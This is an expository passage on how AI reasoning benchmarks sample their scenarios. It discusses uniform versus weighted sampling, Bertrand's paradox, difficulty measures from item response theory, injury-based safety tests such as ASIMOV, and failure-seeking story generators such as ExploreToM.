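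BigToM shows the same thing for social reasoning. Gandhi and colleagues tested a 2023 version of GPT-4 on stories that didn't state the character's original belief. The model answered both the true-belief and the false-belief version correctly for 97% of stories when asked what the character believed, 79% when asked what she would do, and 40% when asked to infer her belief from her action. People also found the last question hard, with 82% correct on the true-belief version and 72% on the false-belief one. Scoring the two versions together matters because a model that overlooks the swap will answer the false-belief version correctly by accident. A natural sample rarely contains two scenes that differ in just one respect.

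An overall average can hide such differences. *Pixels to Principles* (Ballout, Jassim and Bruni, 2025) tested models that accept video on GRASP, which has 16 scenes about physics with 128 possible and 128 impossible videos each. No model averaged more than 54%. But InternVL 2.5 scored 97.7% on a scene about gravity and support when the researchers asked it to describe the video first. With 256 videos in the scene, luck can't explain that score. Even if the model's overall average was the full 54%, it averaged only about 51% on the other fifteen scenes, where guessing would score about 50%.

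On IntPhys 2 the failures were more general. The best system Bordes and colleagues tested was V-JEPA 2, a video-prediction model, which scored 57.5% on the main set, while people scored 96.4%. Among language models that accept video, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 64% on simple scenes and 54% on the most realistic ones. These figures may slightly overstate the models' ability, because the researchers ran most of them about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. All the models in these experiments date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

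### What the average stands for

A score averaged over uniform draws estimates the share of the generator's parameter space on which the model is right. As with the two-block stacks, the score depends heavily on where the designer ends each range. On the logic task, o1 averages about 72% over all six combinations of depth and number of propositions. The average would have been 88% if Malek and colleagues had stopped at depth 8, and 58% if they had left out depth 4.

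Larger parameters could have lowered the average further, since the tasks are designed so that every current model fails once the parameters are large enough. In the counting task, o1 was almost perfect with up to six words and a minimum text length of 150. With three or more words and a minimum length of 2,000, its accuracy fell below 40%. The curve of accuracy against text length is therefore more useful than any single average.

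IntPhys 2 is an extreme case, because half of its videos show impossible events, such as balls passing through bricks, that would never appear in a natural sample. V-JEPA 2's score of 57.5% measures how well the model can tell possible events from impossible ones, as the benchmark's designers intended. It does not estimate how often the model would be right about everyday events.

Even when every scenario is possible, one drawn uniformly over many parameters usually has an extreme value for at least one of them. Suppose that for each of ten parameters, the middle 80% of the range is ordinary and the rest is extreme. The chance that all ten values are ordinary is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, so nearly nine scenarios in ten contain at least one extreme value. These scenarios help find a model's weaknesses, but they make its average score a poor guide to how it performs in ordinary ones.

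### Side length or volume?

Suppose a test asks how a wooden cube will behave, and the cubes have sides of up to 10 cm. A hypothetical model is right whenever the side is under 5 cm and wrong otherwise. If the tester draws the side length uniformly, half of the cubes are under 5 cm and the model scores 50%. A tester who draws the volume uniformly, between 0 and 1,000 cm³, gets a different result. A 5 cm cube has a volume of 125 cm³, so the model scores

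$$\frac{5^3}{10^3} = 12.5\%.$$

If the tester draws the area of a face uniformly, the score is 25%. All three generators can produce the same cubes, and each gives every size equal weight by its own measure.

Joseph Bertrand published an example of this problem in 1889. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, then draw a chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) at random. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle has no definite value until someone specifies how to pick the chord. If both ends are random points on the circle, turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first end. The chord is longer when its other end falls on the third of the circle between the other two corners, so the probability is 1/3. If the chord's distance from the centre is uniform between zero and the radius, the chord is longer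 when it passes within half a radius of the centre, so the probability is 1/2. If the chord's midpoint is a random point in the disc, the chord is longer when the midpoint falls in an inner disc with half the radius. That inner disc has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

The same problem arises for parameters without a numerical scale. A generator might have two settings for Anna, who either sees her flatmate move the keys or doesn't. If the two are equally likely, half of the stories involve a false belief. Another designer might divide the second setting into three, in which Anna is in the next room, asleep, or looking at her phone. If all four settings are equally likely, three quarters of the stories involve a false belief.

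A tester may have good reasons to prefer one measure. For two identical blocks, stability depends on the overhang as a fraction of the width, so it is sensible to draw that fraction rather than the overhang in centimetres. But the tester has to defend this judgement about physics, and another tester may have equally good reasons for a different measure. Reporting how accuracy changes along the range is safer, because the model starts to fail at the same cube whether size is measured by side (5 cm) or volume (125 cm³). Readers who prefer a different weighting can then use the reported accuracies to calculate their own average.

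### Independent draws and rejected settings

A generator that draws an object and its hiding place independently will eventually produce impossible stories, such as one in which Anna puts a sofa in a drawer. The ExploreToM paper, which describes a program that generates social stories, makes this criticism of ToMi, an older test built from templates. A model's wrong answer to such a story may result from the impossible placement rather than from a failure to understand false beliefs. The tester can add a rule that large objects don't go into small places, but someone has to think of each such rule and write it down.

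Long stories also far outnumber short ones, so they can dominate the test. Suppose ten different events can happen at each step and a story has between one and five steps. Of the 111,110 possible stories, 100,000 have five steps. If the tester gives every story the same chance, about 90% of the test will consist of five-step stories. The tester can prevent this by drawing the length uniformly first, then drawing each event uniformly. A particular one-step story is then 10,000 times as likely as a particular five-step story.

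Most physical scenes drawn at random are too easy. For example, if two balls, each 10 cm across, roll towards each other along parallel lines placed at random on a floor four metres wide, they collide only when the lines are less than 10 cm apart. This happens about 5% of the time, so a model that always predicts a miss scores 95%. A tester can fix this by keeping equal numbers of hits and misses, but the positions are then no longer drawn uniformly, because the lines are less than 10 cm apart in half the scenes.

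The rejection step also changes the distribution, and testers may not notice. Suppose a test asks what happens when someone pushes a stack, so every stack has to stand before the push. The tester draws the number of blocks evenly from two to six, and each block added to the first has an even chance of bringing the stack down. The generator discards the stacks that fall. A two-block stack survives half the time and a six-block stack one time in 32, so 52% of the remaining stacks have two blocks and only 3% have six. Testers can correct this by holding the number of blocks constant and redrawing only the other parameters until the stack stands. They should also publish the share of settings that the filter rejects in each cell, because readers can't otherwise tell how far the final test differs from the planned uniform one.

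### Language models as samplers

In many generators, including BigToM, the tester fixes the structure of the story and a language model supplies the names, places and objects. BigToM is uniform over its 25 conditions, but nobody chose the distribution of those details. To build BigToM, Gandhi and colleagues asked GPT-4 for stories from different contexts with uncommon names, and the results included Noor, a barista, and Mei, a pearl diver in a Japanese village. They warn that a model may unbalance the test by producing some situations too often, though they add that human writers do this too.

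In *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) asked three language models 1,000 times each for a random number between 1 and 10. Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 2 chose 5 in more than 60% of their answers, and none of the three models produced all ten numbers. The researchers also asked for an English first name "chosen completely at random". Gemma answered "Anya" about 40% of the time, though the name didn't appear in their sample of babies born in the United States in 2022. Llama 2 chose "Aurora" about 100 times as often as American parents did. In 1,000 answers, the models gave between 129 and 225 different names, while 1,000 draws from the birth records contained 714.

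The models' choices were thus neither uniform nor natural. These were fairly small models from 2023 and 2024, and larger or newer ones may behave differently, so a tester should check the model that writes the stories. Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem by training the models further on 200 names from the birth records. The number of different names per 1,000 answers then rose to between 442 and 490, and most of the answers were names outside the training list. A tester can more simply draw the name, the place and the object with an ordinary random number generator and ask the language model only to write the sentences.

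Statistical tests can show whether a sampler is uniform. When there are few cells, the standard method is Pearson's chi-squared test, which compares the number of draws $O_i$ in each cell with the number $E_i$ that a uniform sampler would produce on average:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i}.$$

For 1,000 numbers between one and ten, each $E_i$ is 100. If 600 of the numbers are "five", that cell alone contributes 2,500 to the total. With a uniform sampler, the total would exceed 16.9 only 5% of the time.

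With a million cells this method fails, because almost every cell is empty. The tester can instead count coincidences, which are pairs of draws that land in the same cell. Two draws from a uniform sampler over $k$ cells coincide with probability $1/k$, and any other distribution over those cells makes coincidences more likely. A sample of 5,000 draws contains about 12.5 million pairs, so a uniform sampler over a million cells should produce about 12 or 13 coincidences, while one that uses only a tenth of the cells will produce about 125. The test needs far fewer draws than there are cells, but it only checks uniformity over the cells the tester has defined, so a generator of cubes could pass when the cells are equal intervals of side length but fail when they are equal intervals of volume.

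### Difficulty as the parameter

The parameters so far describe what is in a scenario, but *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes each item by a single number, its difficulty $z$, which runs from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). For a benchmark with $n$ items, the sampling distribution $q$ puts weight $1/n$ at each item's difficulty, and $p$ is again the target distribution. For two models $A$ and $B$, let $\Delta(z)$ be the gap between their success rates on items of difficulty $z$, and let $D_q$ and $D_p$ be the average gap under $q$ and $p$.

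Their first theorem limits how misleading the benchmark's gap can be. It requires that $\Delta$ never changes by more than $L$ per unit of difficulty. Then

$$|D_q - D_p| \le L\, W_1(q,p),$$

where $W_1$ is the *Wasserstein distance* between the distributions. Think of each distribution as a heap of sand spread along a ruler. $W_1$ is the average distance the sand has to travel to turn one heap into the other by the shortest route. The proof follows the sand. A grain that moves a distance $d$ changes the value of $\Delta$ at its position by at most $Ld$, and averaging over all the grains gives the bound. If the true gap $D_p$ is larger than $L\,W_1$, the benchmark must rank the two models correctly.

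To measure difficulty, Sun and colleagues used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test taker and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form, a model with ability $\theta$ answers an item with difficulty $b$ correctly with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

For most benchmarks, they fitted this formula to the answers of 12 language models with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters. They then rescaled the difficulties so that each benchmark's easiest item is at 0 and its hardest is at 1.

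They calculated the distance from the uniform distribution for 25 well-known benchmarks. The distances ranged from 0.036 for CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether models can reproduce published research, to 0.178 for ScienceQA, a school-science test. Ten were at least 0.10. The benchmarks cover mathematics, coding, logic, science, medicine and other subjects, but none tests intuitive physics or reasoning about beliefs.

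The error that a distance of 0.10 can cause depends on $L$. In the formula above, a model's success rate never changes by more than 0.25 per unit of $b$, and neither does the gap between two models. If a benchmark's easiest and hardest items are six units apart, $L$ is at most 1.5 on the rescaled axis, and the gap between two models could be off by up to 15 percentage points. The actual error will usually be much smaller, because few pairs of models differ in the way that produces the largest error. The ten benchmarks may therefore rank models correctly, but the theorem can't rule out ranking errors when scores are close.

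Random variation in the models' answers is a second source of error. With $k$ attempts at each item, the theorem's bound must increase by $\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)/(nk)}$ to hold with probability $1-\delta$. With eight attempts at each of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500, the increase is 4.3 points at 95% confidence. More attempts reduce this part of the error but leave $L\,W_1$ unchanged.

### Gaps between items

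A benchmark can be close to uniform overall and still have no items within some range of difficulty. Sun and colleagues define the *maximum gap* $G$ as the longest stretch of the difficulty axis without an item. They ask whether a statistical test on the benchmark could detect that a model has improved by at least $a$ across some interval of width $w$. If $w$ is no larger than $G$, the improvement may fall entirely inside the gap. The model's probability of answering each item correctly is then unchanged, so in the worst case no test can do better than guessing, however often the model repeats the benchmark. If $w$ is larger than $G$, the interval must contain at least one item, and a test can detect the improvement if the model repeats the benchmark enough times.

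Eight of the 25 benchmarks have a maximum gap of at least 0.10. The largest is 0.217, in a set of 40 problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions. Small benchmarks naturally have larger gaps, but HumanEval, a coding test with 164 items, has one of 0.165. To fill a gap, the researchers have a language model rewrite existing items until one has the missing difficulty. On eight benchmarks, adding three such items reduced the combined length of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

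The worst case in this theorem is rather artificial. It needs a model that improves sharply at one difficulty and not at all at the next, whereas the first theorem assumes that differences between success rates change gradually. If the improvement also changes by at most $L$ per unit of difficulty, it must taper off on both sides, and it can go completely undetected only if the gap in difficulty is at least $w + 2a/L$. With $L = 1.5$ as before, an improvement of 20 points across a twentieth of the scale would need a gap of about 0.32, wider than any that Sun and colleagues found. In a narrower gap, a few items at the edge might still show a change too small to notice in practice.

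The rescaling also prevents the measure from detecting a gap at either end of the difficulty range, because the easiest item in the set always sits at 0 and the hardest at 1. A set of only obvious stacking problems could have no large gaps, even though it contains no delicately balanced towers.

### Does an argument for uniformity avoid the choice of scale?

Sun and colleagues compare benchmarks with the uniform distribution because, they argue, it is the right default when a tester doesn't know where on the difficulty scale two models differ. Their second theorem supports this. Suppose the gap $\Delta(z)$ can be anything between $-1$ and $1$, but its average over the scale is known to be $\rho$:

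$$\int_0^1 \Delta(z)\,dz = \rho.$$

Suppose a tester chooses a target $p$, and an opponent then chooses the $\Delta$ that minimizes the average gap under $p$. By the theorem, the largest average gap the tester can guarantee is $\rho$, and only the uniform distribution guarantees it. The uniform distribution is therefore the unique *maximin* choice, the one with the best worst case.

For example, suppose model $A$ is ahead of model $B$ by 20 points on average, so $\rho = 0.2$. With a uniform target, the measured gap is 20 points however the opponent arranges it. Now suppose the tester puts 70% of the weight on the harder half of the scale. The opponent can let $B$ win on 40% of the scale, all of it in the harder half, and let $A$ win everywhere else, each by the maximum amount. The average over the scale is still $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. But the part where $B$ wins carries 56% of the weight, so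 the measured gap is $0.44 - 0.56 = -0.12$, and $B$ appears to be ahead. Any uneven target lets the opponent lower the measured gap in the same way, by placing $A$'s advantage where the weight is lowest.

The proof is correct, but it does not solve the problem of the cubes, because the integral in its premise already averages the gap evenly over $z$. Suppose another tester measures difficulty by $u = z^2$, which keeps the items in the same order, and assumes that the average gap over $u$ is known. The same proof then makes the distribution uniform in $u$ the unique best choice. Each target does badly under the other tester's assumption. A target uniform in $u$ can show a gap of $-28$ points when the average gap over $z$ is 20 points, and a target uniform in $z$ can show $-26$ when the average over $u$ is 20. More generally, a tester can start from any distribution with some weight on every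 part of the scale, assume that the average gap under it is known, and prove that this distribution is the best target. The theorem shows how to preserve an average that somebody has already chosen. Sun and colleagues describe the uniform target as a neutral default, not as the best in every case, but it is neutral only on the scale they use.

That scale is partly a convention. The formula from item response theory has an equivalent version in which ability is $A = e^{\theta}$, difficulty is $D = e^{b}$, and the probability of a correct answer is $A/(A+D)$. Both versions make identical predictions, so no set of answers can be evidence for one over the other. But they space items differently. If three items have $b$ equal to $-3$, 0 and 3, and each scale is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the middle item sits at 0.5 on the $b$ scale and at about 0.05 on the $D$ scale. A tester could also measure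 difficulty by an item's rank within its benchmark, and all 25 benchmarks would then be spread evenly over the scale, as long as no two items tied. The finding about the ten benchmarks therefore depends on the choice of the $b$ scale, although that scale is common in educational testing.

There is also some experimental evidence for moving towards uniformity. Sun and colleagues removed items from eight mathematics benchmarks until the remaining items were closer to uniform on their scale. They then compared each benchmark's ranking of the models with the ranking based on the average of the other seven. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while removing the same number of items at random gave 0.895. About 60% of the improvement came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, which rose from 0.601 to 0.790, and three of the eight didn't improve. Removing items where difficulties are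 concentrated can evidently help when a benchmark ranks models differently from similar benchmarks. But the comparison was only with other mathematics tests, so it isn't evidence that a uniform sample of stacks or stories would rank models in the same order as situations from everyday life would.

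## Weighting scenarios toward rare and consequential cases

A natural sample of stacks will contain few crates balanced above walkways, and a uniform sample gives them no more weight than toy bricks. Testers who worry about the damage a mistake could do therefore choose scenarios differently. Some take them from accident records. Some rate how much damage a mistake would do in each scenario, then draw scenarios with probability proportional to their frequency times that rating. Others search for scenarios that a particular model gets wrong. Scores from these methods mean different things, even though people describe all of them as testing "edge cases" or "the long tail".

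### Rare, consequential and difficult

A scenario can be rare without being consequential or difficult, and much of the confusion about weighting comes from treating these properties as the same. Suppose somebody puts a rubber duck in a teapot, closes the lid and carries the teapot upstairs. This scenario is rare, but it is easy to say where the duck is, and nothing bad happens if a model gets it wrong.

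A small child at the top of an open staircase is a common danger and easy to recognise, but a mistake could be fatal. The National Safety Council's *Consumer Product Injuries* reports that American emergency departments treated about 3.1 million injuries associated with stairs, ramps, landings and floors in 2024.

In one possible scenario, a family of five is unloading the dishwasher. People wander in and out, someone moves the measuring jug twice, and the task is to predict where each person thinks the others will look for it. Scenes like this are common and have almost no consequences, but tracking all those beliefs is difficult.

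Rare cases tend to be difficult for language models. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, explain that training adjusts a model less for facts that seldom appear in the text, so the model learns them less reliably. They cite a study in which open-source models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt included the relevant symptoms. These cases are rare, consequential and difficult. But the explanation is about rarity in text, and a situation can be rare in text but common in life, such as a cup staying on a table. A tester who picks rare scenarios in order to find consequential ones will get many that are merely odd, such as a duck in a teapot, and may miss common but consequential ones, such as those involving stairs.

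### Questions built from injury reports

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether models that might control a robot understand physical danger. Many of their scenarios come from injury records in the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), which the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) runs. According to CPSC's *Neiss Frequently Asked Questions*, the data come from emergency departments at about 100 hospitals, a probability sample of the more than 5,000 US hospitals that have one. CPSC groups the hospitals by location and emergency department size, with a separate group for children's hospitals. Few benchmarks have such a well-documented sampling frame. Each record includes a diagnosis code and a very short narrative, for example that a 56-year-old woman cut her finger while cleaning kitchen tongs.

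To build the original benchmark, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues started with 338,265 injury cases from 2023 (*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, 2025). They had a language model take the point of view of the injured person or someone nearby and propose actions that would make the injury more or less likely. In one scenario, a 51-year-old man is slicing carrots on a mandoline, and the question is whether forgetting to use the guard is undesirable.

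The researchers then reweighted the injury types to make the set more varied. To make questions harder, they also had a language model add a statement that should reverse the correct answer. For example, one question is whether it is unsafe to mow across a steep, slippery slope or up and down it, and the harder version adds that the mower has roll-over protection and excellent traction. The test therefore selects for difficulty as well as harm, and its average score no longer represents the injuries in the records.

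*Gemini Robotics 1.5* gives better coverage of rare real-world injuries as one reason for the upgrade to ASIMOV-2.0. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) describe the new version in detail in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* They rebalanced the 2023 injury narratives across diagnosis codes, then used one language model to turn them into scenarios and another to criticise the drafts. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill in his mouth from his grandmother's pill case. The model being tested has to say which injury is most likely, how severe it would be, whether telling the grandmother at once would reduce the risk, and how severe the likely injury would be after that. Five people answered these questions for each scenario, and the researchers dropped scenarios where their answers differed too much. This left 319 scenarios in the text part of the benchmark.

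In September 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in an average of 92.3% of the scenarios. The top models scored 74% on the effect of an action and 66% on the severity of the injury afterwards. Graesser and Xu (2026) report in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* that Google's robotics models have since beaten Gemini 3.0 Flash at perceiving injury risks, by 6% in text and 10% in video. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) added the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands, flags impossible tasks and asks a human for help (The Next Web, *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*).

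The score of 92.3% is an average over scenarios rebalanced to give common diagnoses less weight. It therefore does not estimate how often the models would recognise the danger behind a typical emergency visit, let alone a typical danger at home. Each scenario also counts the same, although the raters judged 139 of the risks severe, 142 moderate and 32 minor, and saw no risk of injury in the other six scenarios.

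### Accidents that leave no record

Injury records leave out many injuries. The National Safety Council's figures, for example, exclude those that people treat themselves or take to a doctor's office or urgent care centre. In 2020, the number of product injuries treated in emergency departments fell by 18%, with a drop of 45% in April. People may have had fewer accidents, or they may have avoided hospitals. Visits for minor injuries such as sprains fell by more than 40%, while amputations remained fairly stable. People may have put up with sprains at home, but sports injuries fell the most, so there may also have been fewer sprains because people played less sport.

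Near misses and prevented accidents are a more serious omission. The effect resembles reporting bias in text, but here whether a situation is recorded depends on the chance $h(x)$ that it ends in an emergency department. Suppose small children in some town reach for a hot pan 1,000 times a year, and an adult pulls them away 998 times. The records will contain two burns, but all 1,000 occasions matter for a household robot looking after a child.

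The chance $h(x)$ thus depends on how well people already deal with a danger. The better they deal with it, the fewer injuries are recorded, even if a model that replaced them could do a lot of harm. A tester therefore can't tell from injury records alone how much harm a model's mistakes would cause.

A test built only from accidents is also a poor measure of false alarms. In ASIMOV-2.0, 313 of the 319 text scenarios carry some risk of injury, so a model that labeled every scenario risky would rarely be wrong. The video part avoids this problem because 193 of its 287 videos show no realistic injury, though they may be confusing.

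The records are also a poor source of questions about beliefs. A one-line note about a poisoned child is unlikely to record that her father wrongly thought her mother had locked the cupboard, though this belief may have caused the accident. A language model that turns the note into a scenario has to invent such details, and they will be skewed toward the kinds it tends to generate.

### Frequency times cost

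In stakes weighting, the tester states the costs explicitly. Let $k(x)$ be the cost of getting scenario $x$ wrong. With $p(x)$ for its natural frequency and $c_m(x)$ again for the model's chance of a correct answer, the score is

$$S_{\text{stakes}}(m) = \frac{\sum_x p(x)\,k(x)\,c_m(x)}{\sum_x p(x)\,k(x)}.$$

This is the average of cost times correctness, divided by the average cost. If every mistake costs the same, it equals the natural average. Writing $\bar k$ for the average cost, the expected cost of the model's mistakes per scenario is

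$$\sum_x p(x)\,k(x)\,\bigl[1-c_m(x)\bigr] = \bar k\,\bigl[1-S_{\text{stakes}}(m)\bigr].$$

A score of 90% therefore means that the model avoids 90% of the cost it would cause by always being wrong.

A tester can draw a natural sample and weight each answer by the seriousness of a mistake, or draw each scenario with probability proportional to $p(x)\,k(x)$, its frequency times that seriousness, and take a plain average. Both methods estimate the same score, but their precision can differ a lot. Suppose 1% of everyday scenarios involve a severe danger, and a mistake in one of them is 100 times as serious as any other mistake. A natural sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of these scenarios, which together carry about half the weight, so a wrong answer to just one of them moves the score by about five percentage points. With the second method, about 500 of the 1,000 scenarios will involve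 a severe danger. Because the drawing probabilities are known, the tester can also reweight this sample to match natural frequencies.

To draw this way, the tester can go through a stream of natural scenarios and keep each one with probability $k(x)/k_{\max}$, where $k_{\max}$ is the largest value of $k$. With the values above, the tester would have to look at about 50,000 scenarios to keep 1,000, but would only have to run the model on those 1,000.

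The formula treats all wrong answers to a scenario as equally harmful, but often they aren't. Suppose a robot is about to hand someone a cup of coffee. Wrongly judging this to be dangerous makes an adult wait for a drink, while wrongly judging it to be safe may scald a child. When such differences matter, the tester has to assign a level of harm to each possible answer and report the average harm instead of a percentage.

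### Who decides what a mistake costs

The ASIMOV raters sorted risks into minor, moderate and severe, but they did not say how many minor injuries are as bad as one severe injury. Weighting scenarios by their stakes requires that number, and the score can depend heavily on it.

Suppose a tester weights the 319 text scenarios by severity, ignoring their natural frequencies, and counts the six with no risk of injury as minor. Hypothetical model A gets 95% of the severe scenarios right, 80% of the moderate ones and 60% of the minor ones. Model B gets 85%, 92% and 95%. Their scores depend on the weights as follows.

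| Cost of a mistake: minor / moderate / severe | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 / 1 | 84.2% | 89.3% |
| 1 / 3 / 9 | 90.5% | 87.0% |
| 1 / 10 / 100 | 93.5% | 85.7% |

Model B leads model A if each step up in severity multiplies the weight of a mistake by less than about 1.8, and trails it if the factor is higher. Jindal and colleagues also report how many of the severe risks a model recognises as severe. This measure avoids choosing a factor, but it in effect gives every other mistake zero weight.

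The people who might set the costs have different interests. A robot's manufacturer may think mainly about legal claims, while its owner may think about a child, and a visitor who is equally exposed to the robot may not get a say. Money offers a common scale, but using it also involves judgements. If a tester measures costs by medical bills and lost wages, a surgeon's broken wrist will count for more than a pensioner's. Sermanet and colleagues decline to recommend one set of safety rules for all robots because rules have to suit different legal and cultural settings, and the same reasoning applies to costs.

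Testers should at least publish the weight they give to errors at each level of severity before they see any results, since otherwise they could choose weights that make their favourite model win. If they also publish each model's accuracy at each level, readers who disagree with the weights can substitute their own.

Very large harms cause a further problem. Suppose a mistake in one type of scenario would do a million times as much harm as a mistake in any other, and this type makes up one in 10,000 scenarios. It then carries 99% of the weight, so the score measures performance on almost nothing else. The score also depends on the frequency of a very rare event and the harm done by a catastrophe, which are both hard to estimate.

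### How ExploreToM searches for failures

In search-based sampling, a program searches for scenarios that a chosen model, the target model, gets wrong. The tester doesn't need to know how often each scenario occurs or how serious an error would be. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such program, ExploreToM, which writes stories that test *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people know and believe.

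A language model first generates a setting, with people, rooms, objects, containers and topics of conversation, all in one answer so that they fit together. The plot consists of actions from a small formal language. People can enter or leave a room, move an object, change it (by salting an apple, for example), chat about a topic, or tell others what has happened, either privately or in front of everyone in the room. Each action has preconditions, so a person can't enter a room they are already in. Two modifiers let someone watch an action in secret or be too distracted to notice it.

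After each action, a program written by the researchers updates the state of the world, what each person believes about it, and what they believe about one another's beliefs. If Beth salts an apple while Anne is out, the program records that the apple is salted and that Anne doesn't know. If Diane was watching in secret, it records that Diane knows and that Beth is unaware that Diane knows. The program turns these records into questions such as "Does Anne know the apple is salted?" and takes the answers from the same records, without using a language model.

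To find difficult plots, the program uses *A\* search*, a standard method for finding a cheap path through a branching set of options. Here each option is the beginning of a story, and each step adds three actions. The program gives every partial story $s$ a value

$$f(s) = g(s) + h(s)$$

and favours low values. The cost $g(s)$ is the target model's accuracy on the questions about the story so far, so a lower cost means a more difficult story. The other term, $h(s)$, steers the search toward stories that meet the tester's requirements, such as three people and two important actions. The program tries 50 random continuations and sets $h(s)$ to 0.1 times the share that do not meet them.

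Suppose the target model answers 80% of the questions about one partial story correctly, and 40% of the story's continuations meet the requirements. The story's value is $0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.86$. For another partial story, accuracy is 50% and only 20% of continuations meet the requirements, so its value is $0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.58$. The program selects the second story because the model does worse on it. In ordinary A\* search, step values add up along the path, and under certain conditions the method is sure to find the path with the lowest total. Accuracy does not add up this way, and each search examines only 50 partial stories, so ExploreToM finds difficult stories but not necessarily the most difficult ones.

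In December 2024, Sclar and colleagues tried nine sets of actions, each with and without the modifiers, and generated 90 stories for each combination. They tested each model on stories found by searching against that model. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 9%, when objects moved between containers and rooms, to 77%, when people chatted privately. Llama-3.1-70B's ranged from 0% to 75%. Both models are long out of date, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

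### Why a found failure is not a failure rate

A single valid story that a model gets wrong proves that the model can fail. But the program selected the stories for being difficult, so GPT-4o's 9% accuracy doesn't mean that it would fail on 91% of questions about stories with those actions.

Suppose a model fails on one random story in twenty. If a program tries 50 random stories, the chance that it finds at least one failure is

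$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%.$$

Suppose a model gets 95% of random stories right. If a tester repeatedly draws 50 stories independently and keeps one from each batch, choosing a failure whenever there is one, the model will fail about 92% of the resulting test. With 100 stories per batch, it will fail more than 99%. ExploreToM doesn't draw its stories independently, and it scores questions rather than whole stories, but its results also depend on how extensively the program searches. Nobody knows the probability that a given story enters the test, so weighting the answers can't turn the score into a failure rate.

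Scores from separate searches can't be used to rank models either, because each model answered questions about different stories. Sclar and colleagues also gave the same stories to several models, including the smaller Mixtral. The table shows each model's accuracy on a random sample of 1,000 questions from each search.

| Search against | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 57% | 68% | 32% |
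| GPT-4o | 60% | 61% | 32% |
| Mixtral | 68% | 74% | 30% |

Every model does worst on the stories found by searching against it. GPT-4o leads Llama by 11 points on the stories selected against Llama, but by only one point on those selected against GPT-4o. Chance could explain a few points of this drop, and more if a model that misses one question about a story tends to miss others about it, but probably not the whole drop. Selecting stories against one model therefore favours its rivals. Mixtral's scores hardly vary, so the choice of target matters most when models have similar scores.

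The stories selected against Mixtral offer a fairer comparison between the other two, and GPT-4o leads by six points on them. Pooling equal numbers from all three searches also gives a six-point lead. But neither method is completely neutral, because Mixtral may share more weaknesses with one of the two models than with the other, and a pooled test favours any model released later, since nobody has searched for its failures. On a leaderboard that uses a fixed set of such stories, newer models could therefore score higher partly because of how the stories were selected.

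### What search adds

The main argument for search is that random draws miss many failures. Sclar and colleagues generated random stories in which people entered, left and moved objects. In 78% to 87% of these stories, everyone had the same beliefs about everything the questions covered, so a model could answer without any theory of mind. But a tester can avoid such plots without looking at any model's answers, for instance by using a template like BigToM's.

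Search is more valuable when nobody knows in advance where a model is weak. About half of the questions about ExploreToM's stories had the same answer whichever character they were about, so they only required keeping track of events. GPT-4o got 37% of these right, compared with 58% of the questions where characters' beliefs differed. A test designed only around false beliefs would not have revealed this weakness.

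Another argument is that benchmarks *saturate*, meaning that the best models soon get nearly everything right and their scores no longer distinguish them. A tester can repeat the search on each new model to get new stories, which that model is also unlikely to have seen in training. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes similar plans for robots, with programs that continually look for safety weaknesses in Google's models.

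The failures also seem to be more than quirks of particular stories. After Sclar and colleagues trained the small model Llama-3.1-8B on ExploreToM's stories, its score on the older ToMi test rose from 68% to 95%. However, ToMi's stories are very similar to ExploreToM's, and the model stayed below 1% on FANToM, a test based on long conversations.

The A\* search itself added little. The researchers compared it with generating stories at random and keeping those the model did worst on, using the same number of accuracy checks. The A\* stories were two percentage points harder and 1.6 actions shorter on average. Most of the difficulty evidently comes from selecting stories the model does badly on.

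### OSCToM and difficulty by design

Srishty, Sakkhi and colleagues (2026), in *OSCTOM*, replaced A\* search with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn a reward. Their system, OSCToM, searches for stories in which one person's belief conflicts with the belief they attribute to someone else. The stories can include lies, double bluffs and one-way mirrors, and the questions can involve up to four layers of belief.

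OSCToM rewards stories for features such as deception and layers of belief, rather than for making a target model fail. Six small classifiers, trained on 10,000 stories annotated by a large language model, detect these features. One rejects stories without a false belief, and the other five determine the reward, with a weight of 40% on the conflict between beliefs and 30% on the number of layers. Scoring a story this way takes less than 50 milliseconds, compared with about 14 seconds for a large model. The resulting stories should not be biased against a particular target, but the system may learn to write stories that have these features without being difficult for models. Srishty and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend stronger checks.

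Srishty and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 15,000 of these stories and report 76% on FANToM, which they compare with the 0.2% that Sclar and colleagues reported for their own trained model. The comparison is misleading because the two papers probably scored the test differently. Srishty and colleagues report 66% for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B before this training, while Sclar and colleagues report 0.3% for the instruction-tuned version, and two versions of the same model are unlikely to differ that much. In the OSCToM paper's own results, the FANToM score rises ten points after training, and the score on Hi-ToM, a test of layered beliefs, falls from 67.8% to 65.3%. Neither result shows how often any model fails on OSCToM's stories.

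### Faulty items among the failures

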